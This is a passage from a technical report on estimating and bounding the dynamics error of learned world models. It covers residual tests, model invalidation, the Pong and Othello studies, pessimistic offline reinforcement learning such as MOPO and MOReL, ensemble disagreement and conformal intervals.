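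A model can therefore have a low forecast error and still get the dynamics of small disturbances wrong. This is a serious problem for an agent that uses the model to decide how precise its measurements must be, because the coarse model will make imprecise measurements look safer than they are. It matters little if the agent needs only the large-scale outcome.

### Video models and the laws of motion

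Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this view most directly, in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on simulated clips of simple shapes moving, colliding and falling. Because they knew the physical laws behind the simulation, they could compare the motion in each generated clip with the correct motion. They did this for networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data.

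The predictions were almost perfect within the range of speeds and sizes in the training clips. Errors were far larger outside that range, and neither more clips nor a larger network removed them. The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example, so a ball slower than any in training might accelerate to a speed found in the training clips. For new combinations of familiar objects, accuracy was between these two cases. Increasing the number of combinations of object types in the training clips from 6 to 60 reduced the share of generated clips with visibly wrong physics from 67% to 10%.

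The failure outside the training range was almost certainly not structural. A large network can represent a ball moving at constant speed, so some setting of its parameters would have been right. But many other settings fit the training clips equally well, and nothing in training favored the right one. The fifth view relies on a rich model class and plentiful data. This experiment had both, yet the error remained because all the data came from the same range. Greater variety in the data did improve results on new combinations, which supports the emphasis on diverse data in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*.

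The experiment's networks and scenes were tiny by current standards, so its results no longer measure what video models can do. Repeating it with a generator trained on a large part of the internet is hard, because the tester would have to know which speeds, objects and combinations the training data left out. Otherwise, a correct prediction of an unusual scene might come from either a general rule or a similar clip in the training data.

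Chu and colleagues describe a growing debate over whether large video generators are genuine simulators or only produce plausible clips. They propose judging a model by whether it can run for many steps, responds correctly to a changed action, respects the constraints of its domain, and is usable by an agent that acts on its predictions, not by whether it looks realistic. The video model in the 2026 robotics work described earlier, which showed a successful grasp when the real robot had missed, would fail the criterion of responding correctly to a changed action.

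### When the agent does not use its model well

A better world model may not help an agent that cannot use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studied agents built on vision-language models that could call a world model to preview the results of an action. Some agents rarely called it, others misread the previews, and access to the world model sometimes made results worse. The paper identifies the main bottleneck as the agents' ability to decide when to simulate and to interpret and use the predictions.

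None of this is dynamics error. If an agent deletes a file without first using the model to predict the result, its mistake is the same whether or not the prediction would have been correct. This distinction is easy to miss when one language model predicts the next screen and another, or the same one, decides how to act on that prediction.

Testers can separate the causes of planning failures by recording each prediction, whether the agent requested it, what actually happened and what the agent did next. They can also replace the model's predictions with the true outcomes. Any failures that remain after this replacement come from the agent's choices or how it interprets the information, and scaling up the world model will not remove them.

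### Does the error level off?

Researchers can test the fifth view by training one type of model on increasing amounts of data and measuring its error in conditions that the data do not cover. If the error keeps falling, estimation error was at least part of the problem. If it levels off, the next test is whether a larger network lowers it.

A level that stays put still has two possible causes, which the block on two floors can illustrate. It loses 0.1 m/s each second on tile and 0.3 m/s on carpet. The table shows what should happen to a network's error on carpet in three cases:

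| Network | More slides of the same kind | Larger network | Some extra slides on carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the floor type, trained on both floors | Stays at about 0.1 | Stays at about 0.1 | Falls, but the error on tile rises |
| Told the floor type, trained on tile only | Stays at about 0.2 | No reliable change | Falls, and tile is unaffected |
| Told the floor type, trained on both, too small | Levels off | Falls | Falls, but the error on tile may rise |

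Using a larger network fixes only the model whose network was too small. Without the last column, a tester could easily confuse a missing input with a gap in the data, and would not know whether to add an input or collect different slides.

Kang and colleagues' results outside the training range appear to fit the second row. Zhang and colleagues cite another result that appears to fit it, that an earlier version of FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones much better after training on data that included them. In both cases the network could probably represent the right behaviour but lacked the examples to learn it.

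The comparisons of record heat cannot show whether more data and larger models will remove the error, because the systems compared differ in architecture, output and training data. A proper test would involve retraining one weather model at several sizes and on records of several lengths, then scoring each version on the same unseen extremes. Even the longest record would cover only decades. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extremes from physics-based climate simulations, which would fill gaps in the data, but the network could also learn the simulations' structural errors.

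More data also helps only if it covers the conditions where the model is wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* acknowledges that the most important events, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training set, and concludes that a model has to keep adapting after deployment. A robot's maker can record many more hours of normal operation without capturing the fault that matters most for planning.

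## Can structural error be measured without the true dynamics?

A robot's maker cannot record every fault, but can test the model against hours of recorded ordinary operation. The recordings include the robot's actions and sensor measurements, so the maker can compare the model's predictions with what the sensors measured. This comparison can measure much of the dynamics error in the situations the recordings cover, but it is harder to tell how much of that error is structural.

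### Summing one-step errors

Testers can measure drift in a learned model, as forecasters do in weather models, if the model's state consists of quantities that sensors record, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints. They restart the model from each recorded state and add up the one-step errors as vectors.

Suppose a model makes 100 one-step errors, each of size 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about 0.01 × √100, or 0.1. If they all point the same way, the sum is 1.0. The average error size is 0.01 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

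Measurement noise, by contrast, can mostly cancel out. Suppose the model is perfect but each recorded state is off by a random 0.01. Every reading's error except the first and last enters the sum twice with opposite signs, like a random error in a weather analysis. If the model neither stretches nor shrinks differences between states, these paired errors cancel, and the sum stays at about 0.014 however long the recording is.

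A sum that grows with the square root of the number of steps could result from model error that varies from state to state, or from chance events that no model could predict. A sum that grows in proportion to the number of steps indicates a systematic error, but a missing friction term, a wrong friction value, and a speed sensor that always reads too high would all produce this growth. The sensor would do so because every restart would begin with the same initial-condition error.

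Summing over a long recording can also hide an error. If the block slides right and then back left, the frictionless model's velocity errors have opposite signs in the two directions and cancel. Summing over short stretches, or grouping the errors by state and action, is safer.

Even so, the sum of the errors is more informative than their individual sizes, especially when the sensors take readings often. Schoukens and Ljung point out that a very simple linear model can often predict one step ahead well if the sampling rate is high enough. With 100 readings a second, the frictionless model overestimates the block's speed by only 0.001 m/s per step, but after 100 steps the errors add up to 0.1 m/s.

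### When there is no recorded state to restart from

To measure drift, the tester needs a complete recorded state that can be subtracted from the model's state. Orrell and colleagues define the true path as a projection of the real system into the model's variables, and note that a different projection gives a different true path.

If a camera records only the block's position, the tester has no recorded speed to restart the model from. The tester can estimate the speed from two frames, or run the model over earlier frames until it produces its own estimate. Either way, a wrong estimate adds initial-condition error to every restart, so the one-step errors no longer measure only the error in the model's dynamics.

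Error is also hard to measure in a latent model, which predicts a compact code instead of the observation itself. The numbers in the code have no fixed physical meaning, so they can't be compared directly with the true state of the world. A tester can encode the next real frame and compare that code with the predicted one, but the encoder is part of the model, and an encoder that gave every frame the same code would reduce this error to zero. Comparing decoded images with real frames avoids this problem, but the average pixel error barely changes when a ball that covers only a few pixels disappears from a video game.

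### Separating structural from estimation error

*The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes the error that a model adds at each step as "model structural error". Under this report's narrower definition, part of that error may be estimation error.

Training the model on progressively larger datasets can show how much of its error more data would not remove. For many simple models, the average squared error on new data from the same source falls roughly as A + B/m, where m is the number of recorded transitions and A is the level at which the error plateaus. Suppose the error is 0.09 with 1,000 transitions, 0.07 with 2,000 and 0.06 with 4,000. Each doubling halves the part that data can remove, so the error approaches 0.05. Neural networks may improve more slowly than this formula implies, so a gradual decline can look like a plateau.

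The plateau contains both structural error and noise. If a larger network or an additional input lowers it from 0.05 to 0.03, that 0.02 was structural error in the original model. If a larger network does not lower it, both networks may still lack an input, such as the floor type.

Another test uses the *residuals*, the differences between the observed next states and the predicted ones. The tester trains a second model to predict the residuals from the state and action, and scores it on data that neither model has seen. Noise can't be predicted from the state and action, so any part of the residuals that the second model predicts correctly is error in the first model. If the second model accounts for 0.02 of the remaining squared error, the dynamics error is at least that large. This predictable error is structural only if no setting of the first model's parameters would have removed it.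 Engineers have long used a version of this test, and *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) describes correlation analysis of residuals as the main theme of validation in system identification.

The residual test can miss a hidden variable because the variable's effect looks like noise. In the earlier example, the network's input does not include whether the block is on tile or carpet, and the network always predicts a slowdown of 0.2 m/s each second. The true speed is 0.1 m/s higher than predicted on tile and 0.1 m/s lower on carpet. If the slides on both floors cover the same positions and speeds, the state and action do not help predict the sign of the residual, so the tester might conclude that the model cannot be improved.

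In this case the residuals still hold a clue to the missing input, because they keep the same sign throughout any one slide, so each residual predicts the next. If the floor were a random patchwork of tile and carpet and the block reached a new patch every second, this pattern would disappear too, and the missing input would be indistinguishable from noise in these recordings. A floor sensor would still reveal it.

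### Refuting a model with a stated error bound

Control engineers have a stricter test called *model invalidation* or falsification. It starts with a model and an explicit claim about how wrong the model and the sensors can be. If no permitted combination of errors could have produced the data, the claim is false. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies this test to blood-pressure models and connects it to the principle that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it.

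Suppose an engineer claims that the frictionless model's one-second speed predictions are never off by more than 0.05 m/s and that the speed sensor is accurate to within 0.01 m/s. The sensor reads 1.00 m/s and, a second later, 0.90 m/s. Sensor error can explain at most 0.02 m/s of this 0.10 m/s drop, and model error can explain at most another 0.05 m/s. The remaining 0.03 m/s is unexplained, so the engineer's claim is false.

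The data would be consistent with an error bound of 0.08 m/s but not with a smaller one, so the model's largest one-step error is at least 0.08 m/s if the sensor is as accurate as claimed. This is a lower limit on total dynamics error, and calculating it doesn't require the true dynamics. More data can raise the limit but can never show that it has reached the true maximum.

The same reasoning can sometimes prove that an error is structural. Suppose a model predicts the next speed as k times the present speed. With the same sensor, the slide from 1.00 to 0.90 m/s requires a k between 0.88 and 0.92, while a slide from 0.50 to 0.40 m/s requires a k between 0.76 and 0.84. No k satisfies both, so every model in the class is wrong unless the sensor is worse than claimed or chance affects the block. We can rule out the whole class this way because it has only one parameter. Nobody can check every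 setting of a large neural network, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit almost any finite recording.

Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, developed a version for systems whose equations are unknown. They assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the outcome can change as the state changes. Each recorded transition then restricts what can happen in nearby states:

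upper limit at s = smallest value of (recorded outcome + L × distance to s) + noise allowance

The lower limit is the largest value of (recorded outcome − L × distance to s) minus the same allowance. If no sequence of states and permitted noise can keep a new trajectory within these limits, the trajectory cannot have come from the system that produced the earlier data.

A tester can check a learned model against the same limits. Suppose the only record is the slide from 1.00 to 0.90 m/s, L is 1 and the noise allowance is 0.02 m/s. For a block moving at 1.00 m/s, the next speed must be between 0.88 and 0.92 m/s, which rules out the frictionless model's prediction of 1.00 m/s. For a block moving at 0.80 m/s, the range widens to between 0.68 and 1.12 m/s. The model's prediction of 0.80 m/s falls within this range, although it is also wrong by 0.1 m/s. Jin and colleagues therefore say the method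 is useful for invalidating a model but not for validating one.

If L is unknown, it is estimated from the steepest change in the data after allowing for noise. This estimate can miss an abrupt change between recorded states, which would make the limits too narrow.

### Maps, board games and orbits

Tests on artificial problems, where researchers know the true rules, can reveal which errors ordinary checks would miss. One common check is whether a model's next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can do well on this check while knowing nothing about the board. They use a variant of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which players may drop a disk into any column that is not full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

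They therefore proposed two tests that use longer sequences. In the compression test, the model must allow the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. In the distinction test, the model must find the continuations that are legal after one history but not after another that leads to a different state.

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers gave a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the street maps reconstructed from their output contained streets with impossible orientations and nonexistent flyovers. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, closing 1% of the streets cut the accuracy of the directions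 from nearly 100% to 67%.

These errors were probably not structural, since theoretical work that Vafa and colleagues cite shows that even shallow transformers can represent any system with finitely many states and fixed rules. The tests measure total error. The distinction test requires the true rules, but the compression test only requires knowing that two sequences of moves end in the same state. For example, if a delivery robot returns to the same dock by two routes and nothing else has changed, its model should allow the same next moves after both, whatever the true map looks like.

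The results also depend on the probability threshold a continuation must meet to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test based on adversarial sequences that does not need this threshold.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalises to new tasks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* For the board game Othello, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. Five types of network scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, even though their top choice of move was legal about 90% of the time. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both, a mistake that can't be detected by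 checking whether the next move is legal.

In the main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planetary orbits from 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions on new orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The team then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three did not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true state, including the masses, recovered the correct law each time.

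The comparison favours that model somewhat, because a light planet's mass has little effect on its own orbit, so it is hard to infer from recorded positions. That difficulty does not explain why the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong. But a planner that needs only the planets' positions might work just as well despite the error. The test also requires researchers to propose the correct law in advance, which they cannot do when the dynamics are unknown.

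### Five world models tested in Pong

Another test is to train a policy inside the model and then try it in the real environment. The tester needs access to that environment but not to its equations. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls this test the gold standard for evaluating a world model but warns that the result gives little insight into which part failed.

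*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to five agents that learn from screen images. During normal training, each agent alternates between playing the real game, updating its model and improving its policy inside the model. The researchers reproduced the agents, froze the finished models and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one, using the agent's own method. The table gives average scores over 20 real games, on a scale from −21 (worst) to 21 (best).

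| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each agent had only one training run, but the pattern extended beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The team left out DIAMOND because it required too much compute.

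They also let a separate controller, trained in the real game, play inside each frozen Pong model. Balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle vanished, and one model failed to respond properly to the controller's actions. The agents' original policies had produced consistent-looking games in the same models, so a tester who used only those policies would have missed the errors.

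A possible explanation is that the original agents never needed a model accurate everywhere, because each time the policy changed, new data corrected the model near the states the policy then visited. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the models at different stages while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent trend, so the explanation is at best partial.

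The drop in score does not directly measure dynamics error. A new policy may fail because the model is wrong in many places, because the policy learned to exploit a few of the model's mistakes, or because the training method worked poorly with a fixed model. To test whether better training would help, the team added a penalty for errors in the pixels that show the ball. With all policies trained by the same method, the penalty raised the average score by 5.8 to 12.0 points for four of the five model types, while STORM stayed at −21. Either some of the original error was not structural, or the penalty moved it to parts of the screen that matter less. The gains may be overstated because the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the same kind of score.

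A learned model may still be good enough to compare existing policies. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) cites WorldEval, a study in which the ranking of robot policies inside a learned model correlated strongly with their real-world ranking. Comparing policies is easier than training a new one, because training favours behaviour that scores better in the model than it would in the real world.

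### Extracting a model from an agent's behaviour

Some agents have no separate world model to test. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour determines an approximate model of its environment. Their procedure recovers this model by repeatedly giving the agent a choice between two goals and recording which one it pursues.

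*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers probabilities from an agent's choices. For example, if a robot knows that its grip succeeds 72% of the time and must aim for either exactly six or exactly seven successes in ten attempts, it will choose seven, which is more likely. Given a choice between seven and eight, it will again choose seven. In n attempts, r + 1 successes are more likely than r only if the probability of success on each attempt is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the robot's two choices place that probability between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 and 0.73. More attempts would narrow the range.

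For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.72, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the extracted probability is within 0.064 of the true one. The agent must pursue goals with several steps. An agent that cares only about the next state can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

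In a test with 20 states and five actions, the extracted models were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a wider result.)

This still requires the true dynamics, because nobody can calculate δ without knowing how well the best possible agent would do. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that plans almost perfectly according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. The procedure then recovers those beliefs, which a tester could compare with recorded data. But if a robot plans badly, its choices may not reflect everything its model captures about its grip.

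*World Models in Pieces* argues that general agents are rarely competent everywhere, and certifies one transition at a time. For a certified transition,

error ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With the same numbers, this bound is 0.007, about a ninth of the earlier one. In a maze with 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when the experimenters placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions.

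The certificate requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. The algorithm certifies a transition only if that probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices, so the low error among certified transitions is partly built in. A tester could estimate the grip's success rate from 100 trial grips, with a standard error of about 0.045, but that is already a measurement of the dynamics. The certificate additionally shows that the agent's behaviour is consistent with the estimate.

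The paper also proves that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's model, because for any agent that performs badly, there is a wrong model in which the same behaviour would be good. A robot that keeps using a weak grip may be planning badly, or it may be planning well with a model that overestimates the grip's strength. Neither extraction method isolates structural error from the total error in the transition probabilities.

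### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a robot has pushed a block 100,000 times, never with a force above 2 newtons, and its model has predicted every result exactly. A push of 5 newtons might slide the block farther, as the model predicts, or it might tip the block over. Dynamics that produce either outcome could match all the recorded data, because the robot has never pushed that hard.

The records are identical in both worlds, so any test that uses only the records and the model must give the same result in both. But the model predicts the hard push correctly in only one of them, so no such test can tell whether that prediction is right, however many gentle pushes are recorded.

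Whether the model has structural error can also depend on what the hard push does. If the model describes the block only by its position and speed, no parameter setting lets it represent a block lying on its side. Its structural error over the recorded pushes is zero in both worlds, but over all the pushes a planner might choose, it is zero only in the first world.

The robot could find out by pushing harder, if its designers can accept a toppled block. Otherwise, the designers need an assumption that connects the pushes the robot has tried with those it has not. Schoukens and Ljung advise against extrapolating a nonlinear model beyond its data unless physical insight justifies it. One possible assumption is a limit on how quickly the outcome can change with force, like the one Jin and colleagues use, but a block that suddenly tips over may violate it.

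## Can the error be bounded where the planner will go?

Engineers measure a model's error on recorded behaviour, such as the robot's gentle pushes, but a planner searches for behaviour with a higher reward than the recordings achieved. This often takes the agent to states and actions that are rare in the data. The difference between the recorded data and what the agent encounters is called *distribution shift*.

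### Coverage and smoothness

*Coverage* is how well the data represent the states and actions that a plan visits. As with Ross and Bagnell's factor c₁, let C be the largest ratio of how often the plan visits a state and action to how often they appear in the data. Then

average error along the plan ≤ C × average error in the data

because no recorded error can count more than C times as much under the plan. Take a model with an average error of 0.002 in total variation, and a plan in which 30% of the pushes are hard. If hard pushes make up 1% of the data, C is 30 and the plan's average error is at most 0.06. If they make up 0.1%, the limit rises to 0.6. If the data contain none, C is infinite and there is no bound, which is why the robot's records could fit two worlds that differed only in the effect of a hard push. C is also uncertain in practice, because the true dynamics determine which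 states the plan visits.

A smoothness assumption like the one in the previous section, which limits how quickly outcomes change with force, can fill such a gap. If the model is exact at 2 newtons, and the real and predicted sliding distances each change by at most 0.5 m per newton, then at 5 newtons each has changed by at most 1.5 m and the model is wrong by at most 3 m. The bound grows by 1 m with each additional newton. Both calculations cover total dynamics error, including any structural part.

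### A penalty for uncertainty

The problem is most serious in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot correct its mistakes with new data. Two methods from 2020 lower the value of plans that lead to unfamiliar situations, an approach called pessimism. Both use a model ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points.

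Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's one-step error for action a in state s, and λ converts that error into lost reward. The difference between a policy's predicted and true return is exactly γ times a discounted sum, along the model's rollout, of the model's error in predicting the next state's true value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of u in total variation can change that value by at most u/(1 − γ). With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalised return is therefore never higher than the true return.

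The chosen policy has the highest penalised return, so its true return is at least

true return of any other policy − 2λ × (total discounted u along that policy's rollout)

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the other policy's return by as much as the penalty, and the method then subtracts the penalty too. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If u averages 0.001 along the best policy, the agent loses at most 19.8 out of 100. If u averages 0.01, the limit is 198, which exceeds 100 and so guarantees nothing, much like the simulation lemma. The model can still reverse rankings in the way *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes, but the guarantee limits how much return the agent loses as a result.

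All of this assumes that u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action. In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that there is no theoretical guarantee that this is large enough. They also tune λ, which should be larger if u is too small.

MOPO worked well on many benchmarks of the time. On D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots, it scored higher than MBPO, the short-rollout method it builds on, in 11 of 12 settings. In another test, the recordings came from a simulated runner trained to move forward, and the new task was to jump. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, while MBPO's scored 2,971 and the best recorded attempt scored 1,809. But on one of D4RL's Hopper datasets, which included expert behaviour, MOPO scored only 24, while imitating the recordings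 scored 112.

### An end state for unfamiliar ground

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it receives the worst possible reward forever. Planning with this altered model strongly favors known pairs, while MOPO's softer penalty permits a few risky steps if the reward is high enough.

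A policy's value in the altered model can exceed its true value only by an amount that depends on α and on errors in the starting states. With rewards between −1 and 1, caution adds at most 2γᵀ/(1 − γ) to the loss if the best policy would enter unknown territory after T steps. For γ = 0.99, this bound is 181 when T is 10, 73 when T is 100 and 10 when T is 300, out of a possible 200. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, not every policy the planner might consider.

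No offline method can avoid this loss entirely. Kidambi and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy rarely leaves the data, yet every method that learns only from those data loses at least a certain amount. If the best policy spends a thousandth of its discounted time outside the data and γ = 0.99, this minimum loss is about 0.5. The corresponding upper bound for MOReL is 20, so the two bounds are far apart at these values, although they have nearly the same mathematical form.

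The guarantee again depends on something nobody can observe, in this case a detector that correctly identifies where the error is below α. The practical version trains four networks and treats a pair as known if their largest disagreement is below a tuned threshold. It got the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, and its average D4RL score was 64, compared with 37 for MOPO. Without the HALT state, policies often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred updates, which suggests they had begun to exploit the model.

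Many methods stop a rollout when it reaches an uncertain region. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for its own method, this is equivalent to sending the agent to an end state with a reward of zero. This is not always pessimistic. If every ordinary step has a reward of -1, the agent gets a higher return by entering the uncertain region and ending the rollout.

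### Five models without friction

The planner could use five models of the sliding block, each trained on a different sample of slides and none with a friction term. All five would predict that a block moving at 1 m/s will still be moving at that speed a second later, so they would have zero disagreement despite an error of 0.1 m/s. In the earlier choice between pushing and carrying, a penalty based on disagreement would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the arm would still choose the push and fail.

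More data can make a structural error even harder to detect from disagreement between models. Suppose each model instead predicts the next speed as k times the present speed, and half the recorded seconds start at 1 m/s and half at 0.5 m/s. With a few noisy records, the models disagree because their five fitted values of k differ. As the records accumulate, all five values approach 0.88 and the disagreement vanishes, but at 0.5 m/s every model still predicts a next speed of 0.44 m/s when the true one is 0.40 m/s.

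MOPO's penalty can do better here because it uses the spread that each network predicts rather than the disagreement between networks. If a frictionless model fitted a spread to its recorded errors, the result would be 0.1 m/s, which is the right size for one step. However, treating this spread as fresh random noise every second of a rollout makes the predicted errors partly cancel. For a block that starts at 1.5 m/s, the predicted uncertainty after ten seconds would be about 0.3 m/s, but the model's speed would be 1 m/s too high. The fitted spread also reflects only the conditions in the data.

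Singh (2026) argues in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that ensemble disagreement can at most measure uncertainty about a model's parameters. It cannot reveal any part of the error that comes from an inadequate model. An ensemble of networks with different inputs or equations would help only if at least one network included what the others lacked.

### How well disagreement tracks the error

Disagreement can still be a useful warning when gaps in the data cause much of the error. Testing this requires the true outcomes of plans the agent made inside the model. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) obtained these by loading each imagined state and action into the simulator and recording what followed. Ensemble-based penalties generally matched the errors best. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the match was considerably worse for these imagined states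 than for states from other recorded datasets, and the paper concludes that better penalties are needed for the errors that planning produces.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used a penalty like MOPO's to train policies for real robots. Singh tested the paper's released model of a four-legged robot on ten recorded 20-second episodes. Over rollouts of up to 100 steps, disagreement and actual error had a rank correlation of 0.90, so the penalty was good at identifying the less reliable predictions.

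The disagreement was a poor measure of how wrong the predictions were. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the predicted spread, 68% of them would fall within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. Even after one step, the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement. The factor by which the spread had to be multiplied to reach 68% rose from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps, so no single larger λ could correct the shortfall at every step.

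The ensemble's design was part of the cause. Its five members shared 89% of their parameters, so they could disagree only through the small parts they didn't share. The system also gave all five the average prediction as the next input, which stopped their differences from accumulating. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33%. When Singh trained models on part of the data and tested them on the rest, fully separate networks reached 48% and networks with shared parts reached 42%. These results cover total error on one robot, and Singh trained no policies, so the effect of the poor scale on planning remains unknown.

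Disagreement seems least reliable in the states where a bound would be most useful. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that disagreement ranked a DreamerV3 model's errors well near the training data and less well farther away. Also scoring by distance from the data made the ranking worse in both transfer tests, while disagreement alone remained informative.

Vakalis also tested whether three models of a simulated runner could predict how changing an action would affect the runner's speed five steps later. All three represented the runner's present speed, but their predictions were worse than predicting no effect. Their internal features still moved in roughly the right direction overall, so a general measure of error could have missed the problem. Five models of another type did not fail as badly.

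Researchers still use disagreement despite these limits. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to send an agent towards unfamiliar regions where it can learn and to remove unreliable rollouts from training. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on driving, robot-control and game benchmarks. This shows that a good ranking can improve policies without bounding the error.

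### Planning for a range of possible dynamics

A planner can also prepare for dynamics that no member of the ensemble has learned. In *robust planning*, the designer specifies a set of possible dynamics, and the planner chooses the plan with the best worst-case result over that set. If the true dynamics are in the set, the plan's real result can't be worse than that worst case.

For example, a robot arm must push a block once so that it moves at least 8 m in 10 seconds, using as little energy as possible. The true friction slows the block by 0.1 m/s every second, but the planner has only a range for this deceleration. It chooses the slowest push that would succeed at the highest friction in that range.

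| Highest friction allowed for | Speed of the push | Actual distance in 10 s | Energy, relative to the best push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s² | 1.05 m/s | 5.5 m | 0.65 |
| 0.10 m/s² | 1.30 m/s | 8.0 m | 1.0 |
| 0.15 m/s² | 1.55 m/s | 10.5 m | 1.4 |
| 0.20 m/s² | 1.79 m/s | 12.9 m | 1.9 |
| 0.30 m/s² | 2.19 m/s | 16.9 m | 2.8 |

A range that is too narrow makes the plan fail, and a wide one wastes energy. If the arm could push no faster than 2 m/s, the widest range would leave it with no acceptable plan, even though a push of 1.3 m/s would work.

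The data can help set the size of the range. A confidence interval for the friction shrinks as measurements accumulate, but it covers only estimation error, because it assumes friction is constant. If the block meets a patch of rough carpet, the true dynamics may lie outside every range in the table. To allow for missing terms, the designer can include any dynamics whose next speed is within some distance of the model's prediction. The falsification test from the previous section gives a minimum for that distance (0.08 m/s in the example) but no maximum.

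It also matters whether the unknown dynamics stay fixed during a plan. Suppose a planner simulates a fast block for ten seconds, and friction is equally likely to slow it by 0.05 or 0.15 m/s². If the planner draws one value for the whole rollout, the block loses either 0.5 or 1.5 m/s. If it draws a new value every second, the loss is usually close to 1 m/s, and most of the risk is missing from the simulation. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction for ensembles, and notes that drawing a new model at each step cannot generally replace keeping one model for a whole episode. A worst-case planner that allows the worst friction to change every second may instead be too cautious, because it prepares for floors that do not exist.

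Another way to narrow the set is to assume a symmetry. If a floor behaves the same in every direction, for example, what a model has learned about pushes to the east should also hold for pushes to the north. This can extend a bound to states the data never covered, but a slight slope in the floor would invalidate the bound. For models with built-in symmetries, *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) certifies where and for how long a rollout is predictable.

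### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval for the next one. It does not require a correct model or a set that contains the true dynamics. Suppose an engineer has 99 errors from cases the model did not train on, and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the limit.

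This works for structural error too. The frictionless model overestimates the next speed by 0.1 m/s every time, so the interval extends to 0.1 m/s and includes the truth. The promise holds only on average over cases, however. If 90% of slides are on tile and 10% on carpet, an interval that always holds on tile and only half the time on carpet still has 95% coverage. (In this context, "coverage" means how often the interval contains the true outcome.)

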